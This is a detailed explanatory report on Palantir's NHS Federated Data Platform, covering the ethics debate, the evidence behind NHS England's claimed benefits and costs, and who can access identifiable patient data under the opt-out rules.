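Nobody seriously disputes that Palantir works for ICE. Pickard-Whitehead reported that the company also signed a contract with the Israeli military in January 2024 to support what it called "war-related missions". It is harder to establish what the software does in Gaza. Stein wrote that the UN had identified Palantir as part of the machinery "enabling genocide". The source is a report by Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, who is an independent expert and does not speak for the UN as a whole.

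Amnesty International UK's *Amnesty warns NHS data chief Palantir human rights concerns are not noise* states that the Israeli military is using Palantir's tools "as they commit genocide against Palestinians". Israel rejects the charge of genocide, and no one can tell from a contract alone which attacks relied on the software. But even a person who thinks only that Israel's conduct of the war, or ICE's treatment of migrants, is gravely wrong can object to a company that knowingly helps with it.

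### Whether the NHS should pay such a company

Amnesty argues that the values in the NHS constitution, the health service's statement of principles, "must extend to every contract". Those values include compassion and dignity. Yet ending this contract would do little to stop the work Amnesty objects to, because the NHS supplies under 1 per cent of Palantir's revenue. The better version of the argument is about complicity. In a piece for *The BMJ*, quoted by Pye (2026) in *BMA calls for NHS to abandon Palantir platform over US ICE links*, Dolphin said doctors could no longer give the "tacit endorsement" that comes with using a product.

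Anyone who wants the NHS to reject companies for complicity also has to decide where to draw the line, because many large technology companies sell to armed forces. The protesters at the Royal London draw it broadly and want the NHS to end all its contracts with companies complicit in the Israeli occupation. Ministers are unlikely to go so far. Amnesty International UK's *Amnesty says Palantir has no business anywhere near patient data* notes that the Ministry of Defence, the Royal Navy and several police forces are also Palantir customers. A government that refused on ethical grounds to use the company in hospitals would have to explain why it still used it elsewhere.

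NHS Analysts Together proposed an ethical procurement framework. A framework would be fairer than a decision about one unpopular company, because bidders would know the standard in advance and officials would apply it to all of them. The campaign would also have to specify whether a supplier is disqualified by any military work, by work for particular forces, or by knowing involvement in particular abuses.

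Palantir's defenders mostly do not address the campaign's objection. Waddell quotes Palantir's Louis Mosley accusing opponents of "putting ideology over patient care". A company spokesperson told Democracy for Sale, in *Revealed*, that the platform had brought 110,000 additional operations and cut discharge delays by 15 per cent. Foxglove disputes that such figures show cause and effect. If the platform did produce these gains, dropping it abruptly would do some harm, which the campaign should weigh, but the NHS might still be able to get the same benefits from another supplier. NHS England points to its competitive tender, but a lawful purchase process does not settle whether the NHS should have chosen Palantir.

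Some opponents object on grounds unrelated to ICE or Israel. Laura Gilbert, who directs AI work at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank generally friendly to technology, told WIRED that the platform was "exactly the use case that you don't outsource". She objected especially to an offshore company learning from NHS work and building products to sell to others, a concern that would apply equally to a foreign supplier with no military customers.

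### Peter Thiel and the NHS

Campaigners often quote Peter Thiel, Palantir's billionaire co-founder, as saying that the NHS "makes people sick". He said this in January 2023, ten months before the contract award, while listing public services that he claimed produce the opposite of what they promise: highways create traffic jams, welfare creates poverty and schools "make people dumb". At the Oxford Union, a debating society, he also compared the British public's affection for the NHS to Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages become attached to their captors. Puntis (2026) adds in *Palantir out of the NHS* that Thiel wanted to rip up the health service and subject it to market mechanisms.

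Thiel chairs Palantir's board. Alex Karp is the chief executive, and the company is listed and has many shareholders. Accounts of Thiel's position are often wrong. Mumrick called him the chief executive, and Amnesty's Salisbury group called him the owner.

Palantir is a major supplier to the NHS, and its chairman, Peter Thiel, thinks badly of the institution, which is a fair reason to be wary of the company's plans for it. His opinion is weak evidence about how Palantir handles patient records, which depends on the contract and on what its engineers can access. Thiel's remarks have probably mattered more through their effect on public trust, because they are short, memorable and easy to understand without knowing what a data platform is.

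### Whether distrust makes patients withhold information

The government partly accepts this claim. In a letter to MPs dated 21 August 2026, the health minister James Frith wrote that he was "concerned about mistrust of Palantir" and its effect on people's willingness to share data. According to his figures, reported in The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, about 20,000 people registered a national data opt-out around the announcement of the FDP in 2023, and about 60,000 more did so in the four months before the letter.

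Sixty thousand is about 0.1 per cent of England's population. The recent rise is much smaller than the one in 2021, when a plan to collect GP records pushed the opt-out rate from below 1 per cent to above 5 per cent and more than two million people opted out. The recent rise may also have other causes. UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data for research, suffered a data breach in April 2026, near the start of Frith's four months.

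Understanding Patient Data, which studies public attitudes to health records, surveyed 1,279 British adults in May 2026 for its *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. It asked those who remembered news about Palantir, UK Biobank or a planned single patient record how the stories had affected them, so the effects of different stories can be compared.

| News story | Remembered it | More supportive of data use (said it did not make them so) | More likely to opt out or stay out (said it did not make them so) |
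|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient record | 40% | 51% (17%) | 30% (37%) |
| UK Biobank | 31% | 43% (24%) | 29% (32%) |
| Palantir | 33% | 35% (33%) | 41% (29%) |

Palantir was the only subject on which more people said the news had made them more likely to opt out than said it had not. About 420 respondents remembered Palantir stories, enough for the 12-point gap to be statistically significant. Those who said the news had made them more likely to opt out were about 14 per cent of the whole sample.

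It is odd that 43 per cent became more supportive after hearing about Biobank, weeks after its breach. It is also odd that 35 per cent did so after hearing about Palantir, since Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) classed 84 per cent of 243 articles about the company as negative. Some respondents may tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests. That bias would affect responses to all three stories, so the contrast between them is more reliable than any single figure.

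People's answers about opting out also don't match what they do. In the same poll, 27 per cent believed they had opted out, when the official rate was 5.62 per cent. This is a reason to discount Good Law Project's claim that nearly half of adults in England would opt out of Palantir's software if they could. People who said they had opted out were also more confident than average that the NHS keeps data safe (64 per cent against 52), so opting out does not always express distrust.

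Palantir has therefore probably caused some opt-outs, though far fewer than the campaign's language suggests. A national opt-out keeps a person's confidential records out of research and planning beyond their own care. MPs have heard that it does not apply to the FDP, so someone who opts out in protest at Palantir may mostly be withdrawing from medical research.

Publicity from the campaign presumably accounts for part of the rise in opt-outs. Understanding Patient Data found that articles on consent and opting out tripled between mid-April and June, as opt-outs rose. Frith also blamed increased media interest. But where the coverage is accurate, people are reacting to the choice of supplier, which ministers can change.

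The more serious possibility is that patients will tell their own doctors less. The MP Martin Wrigley told the crowd at Downing Street that fears about GP data were already putting people off speaking to their GPs. At a rally in June, a member of CHARM, a Manchester mental health campaign, said that in mental healthcare "trust can be lifesaving", according to the Morning Star's *Get Palantir out of our NHS, protesters demand* (2026). A patient who fears that a record could reach the police or immigration officials has reason to keep quiet, whether or not that could happen. Opt-out figures do not measure this, because patients do not have to register what they withhold from a GP.

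## Whether the platform has helped NHS hospitals

Supporters of the FDP mostly cite two figures from NHS England: 110,000 additional operations and a 15 per cent cut in discharge delays. NHS England's update of 12 June 2026 reported that 111,589 additional patients had had procedures in theatres by the end of March. The total to December 2025 was 110,078. The second figure refers to "delay days", which are days patients spend in hospital after staff have declared them fit to leave. At trusts using OPTICA, average delay days fell by 15.25 per cent among patients who had been in hospital for at least 21 days. The fall was 13.58 per cent for stays of at least 7 days and 13.82 per cent for stays of at least 14.

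People who repeat these figures often drop the details. The Palantir spokesperson quoted by Democracy for Sale cited a 15 per cent reduction in discharge delays without mentioning long stays. In a written answer of 9 June, the Department of Health and Social Care told MPs that the platform had supported nearly 94,000 people with cancer or suspected cancer, "with 7%" of them getting a faster diagnosis. NHS England's figure of 6.8 per cent is instead the average improvement, at only two trusts, against the target of diagnosing cancer or ruling it out within 28 days.

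### How NHS England calculates the gains

For operations, NHS England starts with each trust's weekly count of patients treated in planned theatre sessions, leaving out trauma cases. NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* gives this formula for each trust:

additional patients = patients treated since adoption − (weekly average before adoption × weeks since adoption)

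It then adds up the results. A trust that treats fewer patients than its old average gets a negative number, which lowers the national total.

For discharge delays, NHS England compares the average from each trust's weekly returns in the 12 months before the trust adopted OPTICA with the average for the latest 12 months. It dates adoption from three months after a trust starts using the tool. The first three months of use therefore count as "before", which may hide some early benefit.

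The "before" and "after" periods can be far apart. North Tees and Hartlepool's adoption date is 1 April 2022, so its baseline year began in April 2021, during the pandemic, and its comparison year is the most recent one. Almost anything that changed at the trust in between could affect the result.

### Why a before-and-after count cannot show cause

Suppose a hospital is recovering from the pandemic and hiring staff, so each year it performs four more operations a week than the year before. At the end of the second year it installs the theatres module, which has no effect.

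| Year | Operations a week | "Additional" operations that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 2 (baseline) | 104 | |
| 3 | 108 | 208 |
| 4 | 112 | 416 |

If the second year is the baseline, NHS England's formula would attribute 624 additional operations to the module over two years. An analyst who extended the earlier trend would expect 108 and then 112 operations a week, and so would find no effect. The error grows each year the hospital keeps recovering, because the baseline stays at 104. At a hospital where activity was already falling, the same formula could hide a real benefit.

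The national total has grown unevenly. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform* gives a figure of 74,996 for March 2025, and Digital Health's *FDP digital scheduling tool improves theatre utilisation, finds study* gives 80,923 for that September. The total then rose by about 29,000 in three months and by about 1,500 in the next three. New trusts and revised data may explain part of this, but a tool that helped steadily would be unlikely to produce such a pattern.

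Seasonal variation is another possible explanation. On 3 August the *Financial Times* reported that NHS England would change the baselines for both headline measures after staff raised concerns, including one about seasonal patterns. According to *The test that comes too late*, thomaster's article on the evidence for the FDP, NHS England promised the new baselines for its next quarterly figures.

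### Shorter waiting lists without more treatment

Palantir also says the platform has helped remove almost 800,000 patients from waiting lists. That was the total for the Referral to Treatment validation tool to December 2025, and by March 2026 it was 993,477. NHS England calls them people, but it counts the entries that staff close after checking them, for example because the patient has already been treated, has gone private or no longer wants treatment.

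A hospital can shorten its waiting list without treating anyone. If 100 of the 1,000 names on a list belong to people who have died or already had their operation, deleting them makes the list 10 per cent shorter. But if the hospital treats 50 people a week and would have skipped those 100 names anyway, the last person on the list still waits 18 weeks.

Matt Hennessy of NHS Greater Manchester called such entries "ghost patients" at the Health and Social Care Committee in June. Cleaning a list still has some value, because it stops a clinic from holding an appointment for someone who will never come and shows managers how many people are really waiting. But hospitals cleaned their lists before the FDP existed, and Hennessy agreed that they do not need the platform to do it. NHS England has no record of how many names trusts removed before they had the tools, so it cannot tell how many of these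 removals would have happened anyway.

The official count for the inpatient and outpatient tools is even looser, because it includes every request to remove an entry, whether or not staff approved it.

### What the figures for each trust show

In April 2026 Foxglove asked NHS England for the numbers behind its national totals. NHS England's reply of 2 June, *Request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2026), covers 41 trusts that used the theatres module up to December 2025. Thirteen of them treated 9,073 fewer patients between them than their baselines predicted, while the other 28 treated 119,665 more. Five trusts (Newcastle, Northampton, Chelsea and Westminster, Derby and Burton, and East Sussex) accounted for 61 per cent of the net total.

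The falls, like the rises, may not have been caused by the module. Some are trivial, such as five patients at the Walton Centre in Liverpool, and a trust may have treated fewer people because it lost surgeons or closed a theatre for repairs. But the breakdown shows that adopting the module does not reliably lead to more operations. Preet Kaur Gill told MPs that Chesterfield had used the platform to improve its use of theatres, yet Chesterfield was 311 patients below its baseline. Both may be true, since a theatre that takes on longer operations can be busy for more of the day and still treat fewer people.

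A *Financial Times* analysis published on 16 June, the day of the committee's hearing, was also based on Foxglove's data. According to Digital Health's *FT analysis suggests FDP benefits are very uneven*, the newspaper found that Chelsea and Westminster accounted for 183,061 of the 217,846 patients (84 per cent) flagged for removal from outpatient lists across 16 trusts.

Two MPs misquoted this figure within minutes of each other. Andrew George said the trust had achieved an 84 per cent decline in its outpatient waiting lists. Ben Coleman, whose constituency includes the hospital, said it was getting 84 per cent of the platform's benefit. The trust's share of the other measures is much smaller:

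| Measure, to December 2025 | Chelsea and Westminster's share |
|---|---|
| Requests to remove outpatient entries | 84% |
| Requests to remove inpatient entries | 31% |
| Entries closed with the Referral to Treatment tool | 26% |
| Additional patients in theatres | 12% |
| Patients discharged with OPTICA's help | 9% |

The Londoner's *Palantir cleared 183,000 patients from one hospital's waiting list. Or did it?* found that the trust's waiting list had grown by 20,000 over three years, and that the latest year's increase was among the highest in the country. The removals may still be genuine, since new patients join the list while staff are cleaning it. Without the cleaning, the official total would presumably be even higher.

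Stephen Childs, who runs Palantir's health partnerships in Britain, responded to the *Financial Times* analysis by saying that slower trusts could learn from those with the best results. That is reasonable if the best results come from using the software well, but if they come from new staff or a late recovery from the pandemic, other trusts cannot match those results by changing how they use Foundry.

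### The theatre study at Chelsea and Westminster

The best published evidence for the theatres module comes from a peer-reviewed study of the same trust, which appeared in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* on 12 March 2026. It covered the trust's two hospitals, which adopted the module in January 2022. The researchers used an interrupted time series, in which they extended the trend from before adoption to estimate what would have happened without the module, then compared that estimate with what did happen. This deals with the problem in the worked example above, as long as the earlier trend is a fair guide.

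Booked use of theatre time was 15 per cent higher than the estimate, and actual use was 12.2 per cent higher. Bookings per session rose from 3.5 to 3.8 in six months. The median cancellation rate stayed at 5.2 per cent. But staff could still use the old scheduling system throughout the study. Kanthan Theivendran, an orthopaedic surgeon, pointed out that the researchers did not report how many people logged in to the new one.

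The more serious criticism, made by Rhiannon Mihranian Osborne in *The BMJ* on 13 April, was that the baseline period ended in December 2021, when the Omicron wave of Covid-19 was causing staff sickness and cancelled operations. Some recovery was therefore likely whatever software the trust used. Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster FDP success ‘flawed’, finds analysis* (2026) reported that other trusts in the region had followed almost the same path of decline and recovery. Internal NHS data seen by *The BMJ* showed "no meaningful difference" between trusts that had adopted the platform and those that had not.

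Palantir's Louis Mosley replied that the baseline was a 45-week trend and that the researchers had acknowledged the Omicron problem. He is right that they did not compare the module's results with a single bad month. But 45 weeks is less than a year, so the trend cannot separate ordinary seasonal changes from longer-term ones, and a sharp drop in its last weeks would lower the whole projection. Mosley also did not address the regional comparison. If nearby hospitals without the module recovered just as fast, the module probably contributed little.

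### Two analyses of OPTICA

The Health Foundation, a charity that funds and carries out health research, made that kind of comparison for OPTICA. It used public data on delayed discharges and a list of participating trusts that NHS England supplied in confidence. Its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, released the results in a letter to the statistics regulator on 22 July. The foundation found similar levels of delay at trusts with and without OPTICA, and no difference in the trend (Health Foundation, 2026). Trusts that adopted OPTICA had been improving slowly beforehand and continued at about the same rate.

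The analysis also contradicted one of the success stories on NHS England's website, which said South Tyneside and Sunderland trust had cut delay days by 37 per cent for patients staying more than 21 days. The Health Foundation found that the trust's discharge performance had become markedly worse after it adopted OPTICA. Dixon added that staff might still value the tool and that it might bring other benefits.

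NHS England had already prepared a reply in an internal report in late 2025, which *City AM* obtained in August 2026. Koopman reported that delay days among long-stay patients fell by 14.1 to 14.9 per cent at trusts using OPTICA and rose by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent at other trusts. NHS England calculated a fall of 28 per cent for patients whom staff managed directly through the tool.

The main known difference between the two analyses is which patients they included. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's reply to Dixon, *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking* (2026), the Health Foundation included all patients, even those who stayed less than a week. NHS England counted only stays of more than seven days, because it considers those the tool's intended use. In Novara Media's *Hospitals See ‘No Notable Improvement’ After Using Palantir Tool* (2026),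 Palantir said the Health Foundation appeared to misunderstand what OPTICA does. Steve Black, a former NHS data scientist, argued that the test should be whether hospitals manage all discharges better and free up more beds.

Black's test is the right one for judging whether OPTICA relieves pressure on a hospital, but NHS England's is fairer for judging whether the tool does its particular job. The choice of patients probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If long stays account for 60 of every 100 delay days, a 15 per cent fall among those patients would remove nine of the 100, which should show up in a study of all patients unless delays after shorter stays went up. Long stays may account for a smaller share, or the analysts' other choices may matter too. The Health Foundation looked at whether the existing trend changed, whereas comparing two yearly averages can make an existing trend look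 like an effect of the tool.

Hospitals also differ in how much their staff use the tool. By December 2025, Liverpool's hospitals had used OPTICA to discharge 49,048 patients. James Paget hospital in Norfolk had used it to discharge 180, although its adoption date was more than a year earlier. An average across all adopters would understate the tool's effect where staff use it heavily.

NHS England's comparison with other trusts is the best evidence in OPTICA's favour. It would be much more useful if NHS England published it, so that others could check whether the two groups of trusts were following similar trends before one group started using OPTICA. The 28 per cent figure is harder to interpret because staff decide which patients to manage through the tool, and those patients may differ from the rest in ways that affect how quickly they can go home.

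Both analyses may also suffer from poor data. Carroll reported in *Data Showing Palantir's Positive Impact on NHS Riddled With Errors* that the *Financial Times* had found irregularities in the discharge returns of 42 per cent of hospital trusts over four years. Charles Tallack, who used to run evaluation at NHS England, told the newspaper that the evidence on discharge delays looked "increasingly flimsy".

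### The statistics regulator's findings

On 6 June 2026 NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying that it could not "draw conclusions about cause and effect", because it had not controlled for other variables. Foxglove's *UK Government and Palantir must correct public record* (2026) called this an admission that the claims did not stand up. The group asked the health secretary to withdraw the benefits page and correct ministers' statements. It then complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for government statistics, which was also hearing from journalists and members of the public.

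In its 22 July report, *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation welcomed the new sentence but asked for clearer communication. It did not find that NHS England had miscalculated the figures, and it did not tell anyone to withdraw them. Within the limits of its inquiry, it was satisfied that NHS England's statisticians were independent, but it wanted them to have more say over what press officers and ministers' offices put out. It also said it would monitor how ministers used the figures.

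NHS England put the warning about cause and effect on its main benefits page the same day. It also agreed to:

- label before-and-after comparisons as such in its public communications;
- announce changes to its methods when it makes them;
- set a schedule for publishing figures for each trust;
- make clear that trusts write their own case studies and that NHS England does not verify them;
- invite the Health Foundation to contribute to the independent evaluation.

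It promised only to "consider possibilities" for comparing trusts with and without the platform, and pointed out that trusts had adopted it at different times. This does make comparison difficult, but its own unpublished OPTICA report had already made such a comparison.

Foxglove's *Ministers must correct record on NHS Palantir claims after stats watchdog criticism* described the findings as "damning", which is stronger than anything in them. The regulator objected to presenting an observation as if it were an effect. In the August letter to Dixon, it added that the contrasting claims about OPTICA were confusing patients and the public.

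### Whether the benefits exceed the cost

Five sums of money come up in arguments about value, and they cover different things.

| Sum | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £330 million | The most NHS England can pay under the contract with Palantir's consortium | 7 years |
| £780 million | Benefits forecast in the 2023 business case | 7 years |
| £2.4 billion | Benefits that a minister cited in April 2026 | 10 years |
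| £1,084 million | Cost of the whole FDP programme | Whole life |
| £808 million | Benefits of the programme in the latest official estimate | Whole life |

The business case projected £304.9 million in savings that would release cash, £282.3 million in savings that would not (such as staff time freed for other work) and £189.6 million in benefits to society. It put benefits at 4.92 times costs, according to *Federated Data Platform Programme*. This is evidently the source of Palantir's statement that the government forecast £5 of benefits for every pound spent. Dividing the total benefits of about £780 million by 4.92 gives a cost of only about £160 million, less than half the value of the contract. The official calculation may have adjusted the sums for time or counted only some of the costs, but the ratio is a poor guide to the current programme.

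The £2.4 billion figure came from the health minister Zubir Ahmed, who attributed it to "independent estimates" in the April debate. Six days later, a correction in Parliament's official record changed this to "our estimates". thomaster reports that NHS England later described it as a ten-year figure, of which £646 million was savings that would release cash.

The latest estimates are in a return to the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which oversees large government projects. NISTA (2026) covers the portfolio as of 31 March. The Department of Health and Social Care attributed the higher cost to delivering the platform at scale, and the lower benefits to better information about how the products perform and how much trusts use them. The department told MPs that an earlier return had put benefits at £777 million, so the fall must be from a higher estimate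 made in between, probably the £2.4 billion or something close to it.

HSJ's *FDP benefits were overestimated by £1.7bn* described the change as correcting an overestimate. Some of the gap may come from counting fewer years, though three extra years are unlikely to account for two thirds of the benefits. Nobody has published a reconciliation of the two figures, so it is unclear how much of the £1.6 billion difference reflects lower expectations.

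EveryDoctor subtracts the £808 million in benefits from the £1,084 million cost and concludes that the platform will cost around £300 million more than it delivers. Both sums come from the same return on the programme, so comparing them is fairer than comparing £808 million with £2.4 billion. On these figures, each pound spent brings back about 75p. thomaster warns against calling that a loss until NHS England explains the assumptions behind both sums, such as the years and prices used. But the forecast has changed, so Palantir and ministers can no longer rely on the old ratio of nearly five to one. They would need to show why £1,084 million is the wrong cost to use, or which benefits are missing from the £808 million.

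HSJ's *Full cost of federated data platform to exceed £1bn* reported that the whole programme would cost more than £1 billion in its first seven years. This does not mean that the price of Palantir's £330 million contract has tripled. NHS England's minutes from November 2023 had mentioned £480 million, made up of that contract and £150 million for the marketplace for other companies' applications. No public document seems to itemise the rest of the £1 billion. Trusts may face further bills, since Hennessy told MPs that the full local cost of adopting the platform was not well established.

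A saving counts towards value for money only if the platform caused it, and NHS England accepts that it cannot show this from its performance figures. The £808 million in benefits is therefore a forecast that still needs testing.

### The Imperial College London evaluation

NHS England has given Imperial College Projects, a company owned by Imperial College London, a £700,000 contract to do that testing. The university's draft plan, *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), was published in August and covers three years of work. The researchers will begin with the theatres module and OPTICA and hope to add up to three more products. For that they need NHS England to give them access to the data by January 2027.

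They plan an interrupted time series for each trust with enough data from before and after adoption. They will then pool the results, which should show whether an effect recurs at hospitals that adopted a tool at different times and in different circumstances. Where public data allows, they will match each trust with similar ones that do not have the product. Otherwise, they will compare specialties that use the tool a lot with specialties in the same trust that use it little. They will fix the definitions and methods before they look at the outcomes, so that nobody can choose a baseline to get the result they want.

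This design addresses most of the complaints about the official figures. It accounts for earlier trends and how heavily staff use each tool, and it includes comparison groups. The researchers also intend to include places where the rollout has been slow, and to check whether the platform narrows or widens differences between rich and poor areas and between ethnic groups. But they warn that they cannot prove cause beyond doubt, because trusts did not receive the software at random and other changes may have happened at the same time.

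The team plans four focus groups of six people and 35 to 40 interviews to find out how the platform affects daily work. A national survey will follow, with a target of 60 to 80 responses, or about one for every two trusts using the platform. If several people reply from the same trust, the survey will miss more than half of those trusts. NHS England will manage the invitations to the interviews and focus groups, which may make staff who dislike the platform less willing to come forward. The team will therefore need to show that it reached them.

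To assess value for money, the researchers will convert operational gains into pounds using published NHS costs, and compare them with the cost of installing and running each product. They will report staff time separately, because saving an hour of a nurse's time does not reduce the wage bill. They will not put a price on remote effects such as deaths avoided. These rules are stricter than those used in many business cases for technology, and will probably produce a lower figure for benefits than a forecast would.

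The final report is due in April 2029, a month after the extended contract ends and well after the tender for its successor begins. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust suspected that NHS England had taken longer than planned to appoint an evaluator. The theatres module and OPTICA come first in the programme of work, so their results could inform the tender if Imperial and NHS England publish them as they are finished. In its *Evaluation*, NHS England promises to update its own benefit figures quarterly in the meantime.

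## Who can see patient data in the NHS platform

Trusts' instances of the platform hold named patient records because staff need to identify individual patients, for example when a nurse uses OPTICA to plan a discharge. National planners mostly use data without names. The privacy dispute of 2026 concerned an intermediate system, where NHS England receives identifiable records and prepares them for analysis, and some of Palantir's engineers can open them.

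### One record's route to the national instance

The trust treating the 81-year-old woman with a broken hip copies details from its patient record and theatre systems into its own instance of the platform, for which it is the data controller. According to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform privacy notice*, staff see only what their jobs require, which for the people treating her includes her name. Palantir may handle her data on the trust's written instructions where this is needed to run the software. The platform logs every use, so the trust can check who opened what.

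Suppose she finishes her recovery on a virtual ward, where hospital staff monitor patients in their own homes. NHS England collects identifiable patient data from virtual wards, so the trust sends her record to the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT), a separate instance of the platform under NHS England's control. Trusts are legally required to submit this data, according to NHS England's *National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) Federated Data Platform (FDP) product privacy notice*.

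NHS England's *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025) describes the next steps. The law requires a DPIA, a written assessment of the risks to people's data, for high-risk uses. The trust uploads the record to an outer area of NDIT, where the trust can see only its own submissions. Software then moves the record to an inner area with a separate workspace for each project. NHS England checks the record there for errors, confirms the woman's identity against a national register of patients, and adds details such as her length of stay.

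Up to this point, the record identifies the patient. Privacy software from another company, IQVIA, then replaces the patient's identifiers with a code before analysts in the national instance see the record. NHS England can still re-identify the patient.

| Place | Controller | Who can see her name | What the system logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust's instance | The trust | Staff who need it for their work; Palantir where it must to run the software | All access, for the trust to audit |
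| NDIT | NHS England | Approved NHS England staff and some suppliers' engineers | All access, which NHS England audits monthly |
| Privacy software | NHS England | IQVIA processes her name in order to remove it | The types of data passing through and their uses |
| National instance | NHS England | For most products, nobody needs to | All access, for NHS England to audit |

On this route, identifiers are removed after the record reaches NHS England. This differs from NHS England's general account, in which they are removed before a record leaves the trust to be used for planning.

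NDIT holds only a few datasets so far, including those on virtual wards and cancer waiting times. But NHS England runs more than 400 national collections through over 25 submission systems, and it wants NDIT to replace most of them. Depending on the dataset, a record in NDIT may include a patient's address, diagnosis, ethnic origin, sexual orientation or genetic data. As more datasets are added, people with access to NDIT will be able to see more information about more patients.

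### What Palantir's engineers can open

In the July 2025 assessment, NHS England stated that "only NHSE Staff with genuine need" would have access to directly identifiable data in NDIT. NHS England's *System Level Security Policy (SLSP)* (2025), from the same month, states that no external users will have administrative access.

Neither statement was very consistent with the rest of the paperwork. The assessment named the platform contractor, Palantir, as a data processor for NDIT. Under the security policy, Palantir was responsible for the underlying software and managed the systems that held the encryption keys. The policy was also unfinished, with a question mark in the space for the senior official responsible for information risk and a risk assessment that had not been completed.

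In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on an internal briefing note about a new "admin" role. The role would give staff from Palantir and other companies "unlimited access" to NDIT and the identifiable data in it, according to Digital Health's *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data*. Until then, external staff had applied for access case by case. Ubergizmo (2026) reported that the external staff had asked for the change because they found this "too inconvenient". The NHS and Palantir said that strict controls remained in place.

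NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification* states that three Palantir engineers have administrative access to NDIT, where they manage settings and security and provide support around the clock. As of 15 June 2026, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had access limited to particular projects. The engineers could see identifiable data, but NHS England said they did so only for specific technical support, not routinely. Administrators from outside NHS England need security clearance and senior approval, and NHS England must reverify their access every three months.

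"Unlimited access" therefore fairly described what the administrators could reach inside NDIT, but it was misleading about NHS data as a whole, because an NDIT account does not open trusts' instances or other parts of the platform. The figure of three engineers also covers only NDIT. There seems to be no published count of the Palantir staff who can see patients' names while supporting trusts' instances.

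Preet Kaur Gill apologised at the Health and Social Care Committee hearing in June, but changed her account of what had gone wrong. She first told MPs that NHS England had made an error, later that "it was not a mistake; it was a clarification", and then that the mistake was in the wording. She also said that the correction "did not change who has access". That may be true, since suppliers could already get access case by case, which means the 2025 assessment was wrong before anyone created the admin role. But her statement does not address the change the *Financial Times* reported in how much access those people had and how easily they got it.

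Ayub Bhayat told the MP Martin Wrigley that a separate team within NHS England checked the logs. He agreed that this meant NHS England was auditing itself, and called it normal process. The logs are a safeguard because they can show which engineer did what, and the NHS's cyber security centre keeps copies. But NHS England, which wrongly described who had access, also checks how those people use it.

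There is good evidence that Palantir engineers can open identifiable records in NDIT, but there seems to be no public evidence that any of them has misused one.

### The National Data Guardian's statement

The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, is an independent adviser on the use of health and care data in England. Many people wrote to her office through the Not With My NHS Data campaign, worried that contractors could see identifiable records. She replied in a public statement on 3 June 2026 and updated it on 28 July, after NHS England answered her questions.

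The National Data Guardian's office and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, both reviewed the NDIT assessment before NHS England approved it. In her June statement, the Guardian confirmed that the version she reviewed allowed only NHS staff to see identifiable information. Some contractors could also see it, and "we were not aware of this", she wrote. She wanted NHS England to tell her promptly about significant changes that might affect public trust.

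By July NHS England had admitted that the assessment was inaccurate, apologised and promised to correct it. It had also told the National Data Guardian that suppliers' access was technically necessary. She replied that her office does not run the platform and could not independently verify this claim (National Data Guardian, 2026). She concluded that the episode showed how quickly confidence erodes when the NHS breaks the principle of "no surprises" about who can see people's data and why.

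Campaigners can fairly cite Byrne on the inaccurate assessment, but she did not find that anyone had misused data or broken the law, and she still strongly supports the platform's aims. She has no powers to investigate or enforce, so only the Information Commissioner or a court could rule on legality. NHS England is reviewing whether it can reduce suppliers' access. An outside engineer could test the claim that this access is necessary by checking which support tasks require seeing patients' names, but no one appears to have published such a test.

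### The opt-out and the legal directions

The national data opt-out applies to research and planning. It has never covered patients' own care, because a hospital cannot treat someone without using their record. Booking an operating theatre or arranging a discharge counts as care, so the opt-out does not affect most of what trusts do on the platform.

This explanation fits the national instance less well, since NHS England uses it for planning. Official accounts of the opt-out have also changed. In August 2023 a health minister, Lord Markham, promised to reform the opt-out and explain how the platform complied with it. By October the government's position was that patients could not opt out of the platform, according to Foxglove's *The NHS’s multi-million pound deal with Palantir*.

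In her June statement, Byrne said that the opt-out did not apply because the platform was "currently used solely to support care delivery". She removed that passage in July, saying it was outside the scope of her statement and might cause confusion. She did not say it was wrong, but ministers can no longer cite it as her current position.

The opt-out has exceptions that cover much of the use of patient data for planning. It does not stop the NHS from using data that is no longer confidential because it has been properly de-identified. It also does not apply where the law requires an organisation to hand data over. Under section 254 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, the health secretary can direct NHS England to collect data, and NHS England can then require trusts to supply it, including the records of people who have opted out. In its NDIT assessment, NHS England expected such a direction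 to be the usual legal basis for collecting identifiable data.

These directions were also disputed. In the April 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the MP Iqbal Mohamed cited reports that an unpublished direction had disapplied the opt-out for the whole platform. Zubir Ahmed, then the minister, replied in writing on 28 April that the opt-out did not apply, but "not because of a direction". According to the Department of Health and Social Care, it did not apply because no product on the platform was required to apply it. If a future use did require it, the controller would have to comply. *The Direction that does't exist*, by thescouseoracle, reports that Gill gave a similar answer about NDIT on 25 June.

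Ministers are probably right that no secret order switches off the opt-out, but their answers could mislead a patient into thinking that directions don't affect it. An ordinary, published direction to collect cancer data creates a legal duty that the opt-out does not override, whether or not the direction mentions the opt-out.

A complaint about a dataset separate from the FDP may have added to the suspicion. The patient confidentiality campaign group medConfidential (2025) told NHS England that it understood ministers had issued an unpublished direction widening the use of GP data collected for the pandemic.

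De-identification also raised a legal problem, because the privacy software has to read a patient's name to remove it. According to Digital Health's *Patients may be able to opt out of sharing their data*, NHS England had received legal advice that this step needed its own lawful basis. A board paper warned that NHS England might need approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which could make the opt-out apply to "all flows". The later ministerial answers imply that NHS England found another basis, but it does not seem to have published its reasoning.

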